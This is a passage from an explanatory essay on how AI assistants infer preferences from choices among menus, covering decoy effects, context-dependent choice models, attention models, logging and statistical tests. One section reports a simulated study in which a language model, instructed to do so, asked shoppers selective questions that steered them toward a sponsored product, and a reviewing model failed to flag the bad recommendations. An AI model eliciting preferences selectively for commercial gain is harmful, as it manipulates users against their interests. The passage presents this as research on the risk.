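Like the softmax rule, the formula also mishandles near-duplicates. Suppose half of all people would accept a certain answer, so its score should be zero. If the menu contains two almost identical copies of that answer, each copy gets 25% of the picks and "none" still gets 50%. The formula then gives each copy a score of ln(25/50), or −0.69, which wrongly marks both as unacceptable. Rho and Lee acknowledge that similar answers would require a more complex model.

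The threshold for an acceptable option also depends on the situation. Rho and Lee let it vary from question to question, since people may demand more from a factual answer than from a poem. With an assistant, the threshold presumably also depends on what happens after the user clicks "none of these". People will reject mediocre options if the assistant promptly suggests something better, but they may accept them if they have to start again. Some people may also pick nothing because they distrust the list, as in the movie experiment.

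### When the system gains from leaving something out

The omissions so far have been accidental, but a company that earns money when people buy a particular product has a reason to leave things out on purpose. It can do this through the question it asks, before it recommends anything. Li (2026) tested this with simulated shoppers in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*.

Each shopper chose between two products rated on three features. One product was much better on the first feature, the other was much better on the second, and they were equal on the third. The shopper honestly answered a question from a language model, GPT-6 Sol, about which of two features mattered more. A separate system then recommended a product based on the answer and the product information, with no information about which product was sponsored.

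For example, suppose a recommender is choosing between two headphones with the same battery life. Headphone B is more comfortable, but headphone A is better on another feature. The recommender asks two shoppers whether comfort or battery life matters more, and both say comfort. One cares about comfort more than anything else, so B is the right choice. The other cares three times as much about the feature on which A is better as about comfort, but the recommender didn't ask about it. Because both shoppers gave the same answer, the recommender suggests B to both.

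Li gave the questioner three kinds of instructions:

| Instruction to the questioner | Sponsored product recommended |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% |
| The platform benefits from one product, but stay helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's | 70% |

The mild commercial instruction changed no recommendations, and in 39 of 40 cases the model still asked about both features that mattered. The explicit instruction made the recommendation worse in 12 of the 40 cases and better in none. A simple Bayesian recommender did about as badly, so the problem was the question, not how the language model interpreted the answer.

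This test is very small and artificial. Its 40 cases come from 20 combinations of products and preferences, each run twice so that each product is sponsored once, and all follow the same two-product template. Li invented the preferences, and no real shoppers took part. The harm appeared only when Li told the model to hide the rival's strength. The results show that a selective question can steer a recommendation, but they aren't evidence that any company does this or that a model would do it without being told to.

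The evidence from people concerns persuasion. Li cites two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 participants, in which many more people chose sponsored e-books when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they had sponsored placement in search results. The experiments didn't isolate the effect of leaving options out.

Li also had another language model review 20 of the conversations with selective questions. The model rated all 20 recommendations consistent with what the shopper had said, including five that were clearly bad for the shopper. But it also found that in all 20 conversations, the question had left out the main trade-off between the products.

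## Can a better model of choice correct the errors?

The softmax rule goes wrong when an option's utility depends on the menu, and when the system puts the wrong options into the formula. Researchers have built a family of models for each problem. The first lets the utility of hotel A change when hotel D joins the list. The second keeps A's utility fixed and treats the set of options the person considered as unknown. Models with changing utilities often predict people's picks better than the softmax rule does. But an assistant also needs to know what people want, and the two families can often explain the same picks with different preferences.

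### Utilities that change with the menu

The most flexible approach gives every option a separate utility on every menu. It can reproduce any pattern of picks, but it needs far too much data. Ten hotels can form 1,013 menus of two or more, and fully describing people's choices from all of them takes 4,097 separate numbers, compared with nine for the softmax rule.

Seshadri and colleagues look for a middle course. They start from a result that Batsell and Polking published in 1985, which splits any menu-dependent utility into parts: the option's own worth, an effect from each other option on the menu, an effect from each pair of other options, and so on. The softmax rule keeps only the option's own worth. The context-dependent random utility model, or CDM, adds the effects of single options:

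utility of i in S = u(i) + [the sum of e(i, j) over every other option j in S]

Here e(i, j) is the amount that having option j on the menu adds to the utility of option i, and it can be negative. The model then puts the resulting utilities into the usual softmax formula. For ten hotels, the model requires 89 numbers.

Recall the users who split evenly between hotels A and B, but 60/36/4 once the assistant added the decoy, hotel D. Any effects that A and B have on each other are the same on both menus, so the CDM attributes the whole change in the odds to D:

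e(A, D) − e(B, D) = ln(60/36) − ln(50/50) = 0.51

A softmax model fitted only to choices from the longer menu wrongly counted this 0.51 as part of the user's preference and estimated the value of a minute at $3.52. The CDM excludes it and recovers $2.67 for the menu without D. Choices depend only on the gap between utilities, so fitting the CDM can't reveal whether D makes A look better or B look worse. It also doesn't establish whether the assistant should act on the estimate for the shorter menu.

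Two menus are enough for this one correction, but the assistant needs many more to estimate every effect in the model. Seshadri and colleagues prove that data on every menu of each of two sizes is enough, as long as at least one of those sizes is neither two options nor the complete list. With ten hotels, for example, the assistant could use all 45 pairs and all 120 trios.

Few real logs are that tidy. When the data fall short, a modeler can add a penalty for large effects, which selects one answer from the many that fit equally well. Seshadri and colleagues did this with 3,355 choices in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the odd one out. The full model would have needed 14,279 numbers to cover the 120 photographs, so they used a smaller version that gives each photograph two short lists of numbers, one for how the other photographs affect it and one for how it affects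 them. This version predicted new picks much better than the softmax rule. But every menu had three photographs, so the picks alone could not have determined the individual effects, however well the model predicted.

### Testing whether the menu matters

The softmax rule is a CDM in which every e(i, j) is zero, so the CDM always fits past picks at least as well. To test whether any improvement is more than chance, Seshadri and colleagues fit both models and compare the probabilities they give to the picks people made. The test statistic is twice the difference between the logarithms of those probabilities. If IIA holds and there are enough data, it follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter in the CDM. With n options and varied enough menus, there are n(n − 2) degrees of freedom.

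Suppose 100 users choose between A and B, and another 100 choose among A, B and D, with the same shares as before. The only extra parameter is D's effect on the odds of A against B. The test statistic is 3.1. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so by the usual standard the assistant could not reject IIA, even though the decoy raised its estimate of the value of time by a third. With 200 users per menu, the statistic would be 6.2, and the assistant could reject IIA.

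In simulations with six options, the test's rate of false alarms (rejecting IIA when it held) was slightly below 5%, as intended. A similar test based on the fully flexible model gave far too many false alarms except in very large samples, because that model has so many parameters to fit. Seshadri and colleagues also applied their test to 5,029 commutes and 3,157 shopping trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, where people had chosen between driving, public transport and other options. The test rejected IIA with a p-value of about one in ten million.

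This doesn't establish that one way of traveling changed how people felt about another, because a crowd with mixed but stable tastes, like the dog and cat lovers, can also violate IIA. The CDM did predict new trips better than a mixed logit, which allows for such differences in taste. But commuters also differ in which options they have, so some of the apparent effect may be choice set confounding.

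### Using features instead of named options

An assistant that searches for hotels in a new city every week can't use an effect it estimated for one particular pair of hotels. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, describe options by features such as price and star rating, and let the weight of each feature depend on the menu's averages:

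weight of feature p on menu S = base weight of p + [the sum of a(p, q) × (average of feature q on S) over every feature q]

An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman suggests why weights might change this way. People were more willing to drive 20 minutes to save $5 on a $10 purchase than on a $120 one. In Tomlinson and Benson's model, the weight of a dollar could fall as the average price on the menu rises.

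To use this model, the assistant needs menus whose averages vary. With two features, it must see at least three menus whose average price and travel time don't lie on a straight line when plotted. The decoy example has only two menus, and adding D both raises the average price from $180 to $200 and cuts the average journey from 20 minutes to about 17, so the assistant couldn't tell which change had affected people's choices.

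The model also handles decoys poorly, because it changes the weights for every hotel on the menu at once and cannot represent the fact that A beats D on both counts. It can match the 60/36/4 split exactly only if adding D makes users almost four times as sensitive to price, which is also true of the ordinary softmax model.

Tomlinson and Benson tested their model on several sets of real choices by having it rank the options on menus it had not seen. In 276,593 hotel bookings from Expedia, the hotel that people booked was on average 38.6% of the way down the softmax model's ranking and 38.0% of the way down theirs. In a survey about alternative-fuel cars, their model reduced the figure from 29.4% to 26.6%. For sushi, their model did no better than softmax, although a test like the one Seshadri and colleagues used had found a statistically significant context effect in the same data.

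On Expedia, allowing for different tastes helped much more than allowing for context effects. A mixed logit ranked the booked hotel 32.0% of the way down, and adding context effects to it improved this by less than 0.1 percentage points. However, the context model without different tastes fitted the full set of bookings better than the mixed logit did. With the cars, context effects helped, but allowing for different tastes made little difference.

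A fitted weight can have more than one explanation. For example, people booked more expensive hotels when the menu had higher star ratings. Seeing luxury hotels may have made them willing to spend more, or they may have searched for luxury hotels because they were already willing to spend more. Tomlinson and Benson describe the effects they found as correlations for this reason.

### How much do predictions improve?

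Neural networks can represent more complicated effects of the menu. In *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019) built one that scores each option against a reference point that depends on the rest of the menu. On menus of up to ten flights, it predicted the user's choice 45.4% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the softmax model. Accuracy rose from 30.1% to 31.5% for Expedia hotels and from 37.7% to 38.0% for news articles, though the increase for news articles is within the margin of error.

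Part of this improvement came from how the researchers trained the models. A ranking method that also satisfies IIA, but learns differently from the softmax model, got 40.3% on flights and 31.3% on hotels. So for hotels, almost all of the improvement was possible without modeling context effects.

*DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer network that makes the effects easier to inspect. Each layer adds the effects of larger groups of options, and the designer can limit the group size. A limit of two is enough for the compromise effect as the paper defines it, where two extreme options together make a middle one more attractive. The table below converts the paper's test results into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the option people chose.

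| Dataset | Softmax | Effects of single options only | DeepHalo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings at one hotel | 46.1% | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| San Francisco shopping trips | 17.8% | 20.8% | 21.7% |
| San Francisco commutes | 38.7% | 44.2% | 44.6% |
| Trips in London | 42.1% | — | 52.6% |
| Expedia hotels | 7.2% | — | 8.0% |

In each of the top three rows, most of the improvement comes from the effects of single options, which the CDM includes. On the shopping trips, a version of DeepHalo limited to the effects of one or two other options fitted the data almost exactly as well as one with no limit. An assistant may therefore not need a very complicated model.

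Most of the large improvement for London doesn't require modeling the effect of context. Zhang and colleagues also tested RUMnet, a network that can combine features in complicated ways but doesn't let the menu change an option's utility. It reached 50.5% for London and 7.6% for Expedia. A plain softmax model with a simple formula for utility can do badly even where people's preferences don't depend on the menu.

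None of these tests measures whether a model has recovered what people want. A model can correctly predict that 60% of users will book hotel A when D is on the list without distinguishing whether those users like A best or never looked at B.

### When any preference fits the picks

Now suppose that utilities are fixed and only attention varies. A system can then learn about users' preferences from their picks only if it rules out some patterns of attention, as Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019) show in *A Random Attention Model*. They use the extreme case in which each user notices only one option. The 60/36/4 split, for example, could come from a group in which 60% noticed only hotel A, 36% only B and 4% only D. These users would make the same choices whatever they thought of the hotels.

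Their own restriction, called monotonic attention, is that removing an option from the menu must never make the user less likely to consider any particular set of the remaining options, and nothing else. Someone who reads only the first page of search results behaves this way, because deleting a result on page two leaves the first page unchanged.

This assumption is enough to support a simple rule: if adding option b to a menu raises the share of picks for option a, the user prefers a to b. The reasoning takes three steps:

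1. When the user picks a from the longer menu, either b was in the considered set or it wasn't.
2. If b wasn't in it, the user would have been at least as likely to consider the same set on the shorter menu, and would have picked a from it there too. Picks of this kind can't add up to more than a's share on the shorter menu.
3. Any increase must therefore come from occasions when the user considered both a and b and picked a.

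Cattaneo and colleagues give an example with three products, gold, silver and bronze, which a shopper prefers in that order. The shopper does 85% of their searches on an engine that lists bronze first, then silver, then gold. A laptop shows all three results (20% of all searches), a tablet shows the first two (50%) and a phone shows only the first (15%). The other 15% of searches are on a different engine, where the shopper sees silver and gold together.

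| Menu | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and silver | 85% | 15% | not offered |
| Gold, silver and bronze | 35% | 50% | 15% |

Adding bronze pushes gold off the tablet's screen, so the shopper buys silver there. Silver's share rises from 15% to 50%. Applying the rule leads to the correct conclusion that the shopper prefers silver to bronze, and to no conclusion about gold.

An earlier theory called logit attention makes bolder inferences and would get this wrong. It assigns a fixed weight to each set of products the shopper might consider, and the chance of considering a set depends on its weight relative to the others. The theory can match the shopper's picks from all four possible menus exactly, but only by ranking silver first, bronze second and gold last, even though gold is the best product.

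However, this cautious rule supports few inferences. In the hotel example, adding D raised A's share from 50% to 60%, which implies that users prefer A to D, but the prices and travel times already showed that. The assistant needs to know whether users prefer A or B, which the rule can't determine. The rule also supports no inference unless some option's share of all picks rises, and experiments produce such increases much less reliably than shifts in relative share.

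The assumption of monotonic attention can also fail. If D sits next to A and makes A stand out so much that some users look at nothing else, adding D makes them more likely to consider only A. The rise in A's share would then not show that anyone had compared A with D. Cattaneo and colleagues' model also assumes that people always pick the best option they considered, and that everyone in a pooled dataset has the same preferences. Users' choices can disprove the model if they imply circular preferences, such as a over b, b over c and c over a.

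Similar reasoning applies when an AI agent makes the choice. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) studies an agent that misreads the menu it should choose from. For example, a user might ask for the most interesting economics paper on some topic and get one from a political science journal. The agent's recommendations generally fit several preference rankings, so a user can't confirm that the agent shares their preferences just by checking that its recommendations look right. The recommendations fit only one ranking under a condition called double monotonicity, which requires that the agent's reading of one menu be contained in its reading of another exactly when the first menu is contained in the second.

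### Assuming that the user compared at least two options

A system can also assume that people considered at least some minimum number of options, without guessing which ones, as Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues do in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2021). If a menu has three options and the user considered at least two, they can't have picked the one they like least, because they would have preferred anything else they considered. In general, if the user considered at least *m* of *n* options, their pick must be among their *n* − *m* + 1 favorites.

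Suppose an assistant lists A ($220, 5 minutes), B ($140, 35 minutes) and a hostel ($100, 65 minutes), and the user never errs. The pick then limits how much a minute can be worth to them:

| Pick | If the user considered all three | If the user considered at least two |
|---|---|---|
| A | At least $2.67 | At least $2.00 |
| B | Between $1.33 and $2.67 | Any value |
| Hostel | At most $1.33 | At most $2.00 |

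A pick of A still shows that the user cares a fair amount about time, because A must beat either B, which requires valuing time at $2.67 a minute or more, or the hostel, which requires at least $2.00. A pick of B no longer reveals anything about the value of time, because B is never the worst of the three. If the minimum were one, every row would allow any value.

The method also works for groups. If 40% of users pick A, 35% pick B and 25% pick the hostel, between 40% and 75% of them value a minute at $2.00 or more. This range is wide, but it holds no matter how users' attention relates to their preferences, even if the users who care most about money never look at expensive hotels.

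When a question has only two options, assuming that the user considered at least two restores the ordinary inference that they picked the better one.

Barseghyan and colleagues applied the method to households choosing a deductible for car insurance, which is the amount they pay out of their own pocket after an accident. They assumed that each household had considered at least three deductibles. Earlier estimates of risk aversion had often seemed implausibly high, and many economists responded with new theories of how people evaluate risks. Barseghyan and colleagues could explain the choices with a standard theory and low risk aversion, with at least a quarter of households effectively indifferent to risk. But more than three in four households must have considered only some of the deductibles. People can therefore seem extremely cautious because they never considered the alternatives.

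### The same picks, different preferences

Models with changing utilities and models with limited attention can fit the same data but rank the hotels differently. The table below uses the decoy example again. Its last two columns show how attention alone could produce the shares, assuming everyone picks the best hotel they considered.

| Menu | A | B | D | What users considered, if all prefer A to B | What users considered, if all prefer B to A |
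|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50% | 50% | not offered | 50% both, 50% only B | 50% both, 50% only A |
| A, B and D | 60% | 36% | 4% | 60% all three, 36% only B, 4% only D | 36% all three, 50% only A, 10% A and D, 4% only D |

Both attention columns and the CDM reproduce the shares exactly, and both columns are compatible with monotonic attention. The CDM implies that users who see only A and B find them equally good, so a minute is worth $2.67 if the users are alike. But a minute is worth more than that to every user if they all prefer A and half overlooked it, and less if they all prefer B.

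An assistant that books a hotel for these users could therefore justify always booking A, always booking B or tossing a coin. Even a million more picks from the same two menus wouldn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three already match the shares.

### What could separate the explanations?

The most direct evidence would come from users who are known to have considered both A and B. If they split evenly, the hotels are about equally good. If nearly all of them choose A, the earlier picks of B came from people who had overlooked A. Barseghyan and colleagues call for more data that directly measure which options people consider.

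Eye tracking comes closest to this. Cattaneo and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Reutskaja and others that combined eye tracking with data on choices and found evidence against the idea that people consider everything on offer. An assistant can't usually follow a user's eyes, but it can record which hotels appeared on the screen and which the user opened. If hotel A never appeared, the user can't have picked it over B on that menu. If the user opened the pages for both A and B, any explanation that assumes they saw only one is wrong.

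The records are ambiguous in the cases between these. A hotel can be on the screen without the user reading about it, and a user may reject one at a glance without opening it. People may also look longest at what they already like, so a long look can result from a preference as well as cause the pick. Users who open every page may care about different things from users who open only one, so their choices may not represent everyone's.

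Economists often look for something that changes attention but not preferences. An assistant could, for instance, list the hotels in random order. If hotel A's share of choices doubles when it is at the top, many users had probably been missing it. But this inference holds only if order affects nothing except attention, and in Hasan and colleagues' registered report, order also changed the strength of the attraction effect. Moving a hotel can change what people compare it with as well as whether they see it.

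New menus can help without any tracking. Suppose the assistant offers A and D without B. If fewer than 60% of users pick A, then adding B raises A's share, and under monotonic attention users must prefer A to B. Similarly, if it offers B and D without A and fewer than 36% pick B, they must prefer B to A. Neither result is likely, since D is a poor hotel and most users would presumably choose the other one. Without either result, the order of A and B stays open.

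A test with only three hotels can't show that the CDM is wrong. The model has five adjustable numbers, and the choice shares across the four possible menus also amount to five free numbers, so it can match any result. With four hotels, it has 11 adjustable numbers to fit 17 free ones, so the data can contradict it. An assistant could then estimate the effects from pairs and trios, predict how people will choose from all four hotels, and check the prediction.

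## How should options be offered and picks recorded?

A system can correct for context effects or overlooked options only if it kept the right records, and it usually can't reconstruct a menu weeks later. Developers therefore have to decide in advance what to show, what to vary and what to save. Some of the usual advice rests on experiments with people, and some follows only from theory:

| Practice | Support | Main cost |
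|---|---|---|
| Log every offered option and its position | Experiments with people | Storage and privacy |
| Record which options appeared on screen and which the user opened | Mostly theory | Extra clicks, if details are hidden |
| Remove dominated options and near-duplicates | Indirect, from experiments that added such options | The assistant may remove what the user wants |
| Randomize the order and the third option | Statistical theory | Some users see a worse menu |
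| Let users reject every option | Surveys and experiments with people | Some use it to avoid a hard choice |
| Confirm an inferred preference before reusing it | Mostly theory | The user's time |

### What to log

A basic record contains the user's pick and every option shown, in its original order and exact wording. In the course-selection experiment by Krause and colleagues, models that used the full menu shown for each pick avoided nearly all the bias from showing some courses more often. A menu of three hotels takes little space to store, but stored menus can be sensitive. A list of clinics, for example, may reveal more about a user than the clinic they chose.

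The record of a user's pick can easily lose details. With AskUserQuestion, a clicked label and a typed answer come back in the same field, so a developer who wants to tell them apart has to compare the answer with the original labels. If the application shuffles the options before displaying them, the returned question still lists them in Claude's order. Some questions allow several selections, and a user who ticks two boxes hasn't chosen one over the other. In Anthropic's sample code for approving Claude's actions, any input except "y" counts as a refusal, so a typing mistake and a deliberate "no" look the same unless the developer also saves the raw input.

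The application should also save which options appeared on the screen and which the user opened. The interface affects how informative these records are. In *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018) had people pick a movie to watch, and studied how well the display hinted at what each movie was like and how much effort it took to find out more. Changing these factors improved the recorded feedback without making the user experience worse.

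An assistant could similarly put some details of each hotel behind a click, so that clicks show what interests the user. But hiding the wrong details can distort the choice. Three studies in *Effect of incomplete information on the compromise effect* found that people were more likely to pick the middle option when information was missing, so price and travel time should stay visible for every hotel.

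An AI should also be cautious with viewing times. An eye-tracking study, *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* (2022), found context effects in how long people looked at each option as well as in what they picked. If adding hotel D makes users look longer at hotel A, viewing times aren't an independent check on the picks.

### Which options to leave out

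Suppose an assistant finds hotel A ($220, 5 minutes from the meeting), a second listing for A, hotel B ($140, 35 minutes) and hotel D ($240, 10 minutes). The second listing would make the assistant underestimate how much the user values each minute saved, and D, which is pricier and farther away than A, might make it overestimate this. Showing only A and B avoids both errors. It may also protect the user's trust, since adding an inferior movie to a personalized list led more people to choose nothing.

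The risk in removing D is that it may not be worse. It may have a pool, or belong to a chain where the user collects points. An assistant that knows only price and travel time would remove a hotel that some people have good reasons to book. If 4% of users pick D when they see it, it makes sense to find out why before removing it. A "show more" link would keep D available, and the log should record who used the link.

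The assistant can safely merge exact duplicates. With near-duplicates such as A and hotel S ($212, 8 minutes), it can first ask whether the user wants a close hotel or a cheap one, and then ask which close hotel. This stops A and S from splitting the picks in the comparison with B, but the user has to answer an extra question.

Removing bad options does not prevent the compromise effect. If three good hotels trade off price against distance, one of them is still in the middle. Only a two-option menu avoids this, but it is more likely to leave out what the user wants.

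### Varying the menu at random

The order of the options changed the strength of the attraction effect in Hasan and colleagues' registered report, so an assistant that always lists its favorite first distorts every pick in the same way. Shuffling them doesn't remove the distortion from any single pick, but across many users it stops one hotel from always getting the best position.

Shuffling the options hurts users who take the first one without reading further, because they get a random hotel instead of the assistant's best guess. A developer can limit the harm by shuffling only options that the assistant rates about equally, or by shuffling in only a small share of sessions. Either way, the developer should log the probability of showing each menu, because reweighting the picks later requires it.

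Varying the third option at random makes it possible to test whether that option matters, because it rules out choice set confounding.

### A test for context effects

The test shows hotels A and B with two different third options. One menu adds D, which A dominates. The other adds hotel F ($150, 45 minutes), which B dominates. The assistant assigns users to the menus at random, sets aside everyone who picked the third hotel or nothing, and compares A's share of the remaining picks. Suppose these are the results:

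| Menu | Picks for A | Picks for B | A's share of A-or-B picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| A, B and F | 200 | 200 | 50% |

1. Across both menus, A got 440 of 800 picks, or 55%.
2. If the third hotel made no difference, the gap between the two shares would have a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/400 + 1/400)), or 3.5 percentage points.
3. The actual gap of 10 points is 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 0.5% of the time, so IIA fails for these pooled picks.

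With 100 picks per menu and the same shares, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be luck. The number of A-or-B picks needed on each menu is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

p and q are A's true shares on the two menus, and m is their average. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

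| A's true shares on the two menus | A-or-B picks needed per menu |
|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | About 9,800 |
| 50% and 60% | About 390 |
| 40% and 60% | About 100 |

The last row shows the benefit of using two opposing decoys. If D raises A's share by 10 points and F lowers it by 10, the gap doubles and the test needs only a quarter as many picks. According to *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making* (Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp, 2022), the psychologist Douglas Wedell introduced this design to increase statistical power. Both menus also have the same number of options, so the length of the list can't explain the result.

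The design can also reveal a violation of regularity, even though nobody sees A and B alone. If only A and B were on offer, their shares would add up to at most 100%. Under regularity, adding a third hotel can't raise either share, so A's share of all picks when D is present and B's share of all picks when F is present can't average more than 50%. If the average is higher than chance variation can explain, regularity fails.

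It is best to test one important pair, chosen in advance. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) proved that any general test of IIA with a low worst-case error rate needs a sample that grows exponentially with the number of options. Testing many pairs separately would produce false alarms, the same problem as with the subgroups on the flight-booking site.

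### What pooled picks hide

One person can't supply this much data. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% takes about 780 picks in total, which is 78 years of bookings for someone who takes ten trips a year. The test has to pool picks from different users, different pairs of hotels, or both.

Averaging people's choices can hide context effects. The Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* describes an experiment from *The appropriacy of averaging in the study of context effects* (Liew, Howe and Little, 2016). People read two eyewitnesses' evidence about three suspects and chose which one was guilty. On average, they chose each suspect about equally often, so there seemed to be no compromise effect. But when a statistical method sorted similar people into six clusters, one cluster showed a strong compromise effect and the other five favored one extreme or the other. None of the six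 looked like the average.

Pooling can also create an effect that no individual shows, as with the dog and cat lovers. *Unobserved Heterogeneity as an Alternative Explanation for “Reversal” Effects in Behavioral Research* (Hutchinson, Kamakura and Lynch, 2000) raised this problem for studies of consumers. If the third hotel is S, it splits the picks of users who always want a close hotel. A decoy such as D, which hardly anyone picks, can't split a group this way, so decoys are better for testing whether individual users respond to the menu.

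A simpler mistake is to add up counts across menus. In an example from Katsimpokis and colleagues, one person picks the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times on one menu, then the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times on another, where the two options have swapped roles. The target's share is 60% on the first menu and 40% on the second, which averages to 50%, so there is no context effect. But adding the counts gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, because more of the picks came from the first menu.

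Katsimpokis and colleagues reanalyzed five published experiments that had each tested all three effects. The two calculations led to different conclusions in 4 of the 15 cases, all involving compromise or similarity effects. An assistant that pools many pairs of hotels should likewise calculate the shares for each menu before averaging them.

### Letting people refuse

In the OR-Clarify test, which used simulated users, free-text answers helped an agent recover more of the missing requirements. A plain "none of these" is harder to interpret. Dhar (1997) links it to uncertainty about one's own preferences, so someone may refuse because two good hotels are hard to compare. In Veldwijk and colleagues' survey of Dutch diabetes patients, less educated patients declined both lifestyle programs more often. Patients also declined more often when the questions that allowed them to decline came before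 the forced-choice questions.

Veldwijk and colleagues therefore suggest a "dual response", in which people first choose between the options and then say whether they would accept either. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* (2022), a review of survey methods, also recommends it. An assistant could ask "Which of these is closer to what you want?" and then "Should I book it or keep looking?" Even if the user says to keep looking, the first answer still shows which of the two hotels is closer to what they want. The format adds a second question, and Veldwijk and colleagues inferred its benefit from the order effect without testing the format itself.

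A refusal option may not change the estimated preferences much. In the diabetes survey, the relative importance of the programs' features was similar with and without it, although the estimated willingness to pay for one feature, the exercise plan, differed significantly. *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* (2023) found no significant differences. But *Rejectable Choice Sets* argues that being able to refuse can change how people decide even if they never refuse. The log should therefore record both whether the option was available and whether anyone used it.

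### Changing people's answers to fit the model

A developer can try to make people's answers fit the preference model instead of changing the model to fit people. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple driving game. A van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring, then compared pairs of short paths.

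The researchers considered two rules that people might follow when comparing paths. Under the points rule, people choose the path that earned more points, and under the decision rule, they choose the path that gave up fewer of the points still available. A van that stops to collect a coin may have more points so far than one that heads straight for the destination, even though the second van has made better decisions. A learning system that assumes the wrong rule will draw the wrong inference from a person's choice between them.

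They tried three ways to move people toward each rule. The first displayed the relevant numbers beside each path, which isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing the preferences in advance. The second taught people the rule. The third changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The table shows how often people's answers agreed with each rule, without and with the change.

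| Change | Points rule | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Display the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Teach the rule | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Teach the rule, then switch to a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

The first experiment had 39 to 43 people in each group, but the others had only 9 or 10. The new question had a statistically significant effect on the points rule. However, the test treated more than 400 judgments per group as independent when they came from only 9 people, so the result is less certain than it looks. In a version of the game with random outcomes, new questions produced no significant shift toward the intended rules.

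In most cases, systems that learned from the altered answers were more likely to play the game well than systems that learned from ordinary ones. The exception was when people were taught the points rule and stayed in the same game. Their answers fitted the rule better, but the preferences learned from them were comparatively poor.

Whether this measures preferences or shapes them depends on the change. "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous, and a more precise question can help people give the information the system needs. Asking "Which hotel would you book for this trip?" instead of "Which hotel do you like?" would be a similar change. Teaching people a rule is more worrying. In the main training experiment, people who learned the points rule rated their agreement with it at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for the decision rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed).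 Their answers still matched the points rule about three-quarters of the time, so some answers probably reflected the lesson more than their own opinion.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change only how people expressed their preferences. They gave everyone the same scoring system, so they could check the results against a known goal. A hotel guest has no such scoring system, so the developer would have to check whether the learned preferences predict what people choose without any training. The experiments also don't show whether these methods would reduce context effects, because every comparison had just two paths.

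### Confirming a preference before reusing it

An assistant can also ask the user whether its inference is right. In the earlier example, a decoy led the assistant to buy a faster flight that left the user $120 worse off. A 20-second question would take about $0.89 of this user's time, at $2.67 a minute, so it is worth asking even if the chance of such a mistake is only 1%. Asking usually isn't worth it when the choice is between two hotels that differ by a few dollars in value.

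Asking the user for a reason can reveal things the pick doesn't, for example that they never saw the cheap hostel. But expecting to be asked may change what they pick. In Simonson's experiment, students who expected classmates to evaluate their choices showed a stronger attraction effect. Explaining a choice to an assistant may feel different from explaining it to classmates, but it still seems safer to ask after the pick and without warning. Regular users will come to expect the question, though.

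Context can also affect how a user answers a confirming question. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, list studies in which people's reported preferences changed with the instructions, the method of asking, the visual background and the social setting. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and others in which people sometimes overrode their own judgment when they believed their answers would train a system. Users should know how an assistant will reuse what they tell it, but knowing this may change what they say.

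### When another question isn't worth it

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model how many questions a generative AI tool should ask before it produces anything. Each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two groups with opposite tastes. On each preference, the user differs from their group with probability p. The tool asks about k of the preferences and guesses the rest, and the user's utility is

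n − k − (number of wrong guesses)

One question therefore costs the user as much as one wrong guess. With ten preferences, two equally large groups and p = 0.1, the expected results are:

| Questions | Wrong guesses | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 1.62 | 7.38 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 6.56 |

The tool can usually tell the user's group from the first answer, and a second question adds too little to be worth asking. If p is close to 0.5, the answer to one question barely helps the tool guess the others, so the tool does best to ask nothing.

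Asking nothing can also be best on average when one group is much larger. If 90% of users belong to one group and the other numbers stay the same, average utility is 8.2 with no questions and 7.38 with one. But without questions, the majority gets 9 and the minority gets 1. Park and colleagues point out that maximizing average utility can systematically underserve people with unusual tastes.

They also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The tool had to guess each person's two favorites, and each question it asked counted as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking one or two questions was no better than asking none, and asking four was best on average. When the researchers gave more weight to the users with the worst results, the best number rose to nine or ten. The rankings came from real people, but the researchers simulated the questions and answers and used the same penalty per question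 for everyone, so the study doesn't show how many questions real users will tolerate.

The model also assumes that every answer is correct. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, perhaps because of the other options on the menu. In the example with two equal groups, the utility from asking one question falls from 7.38 to 6.03. Asking nothing gives 5, so the unreliable answers remove more than half of the question's benefit.

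## If a preference changes with the menu, which version should the system act on?

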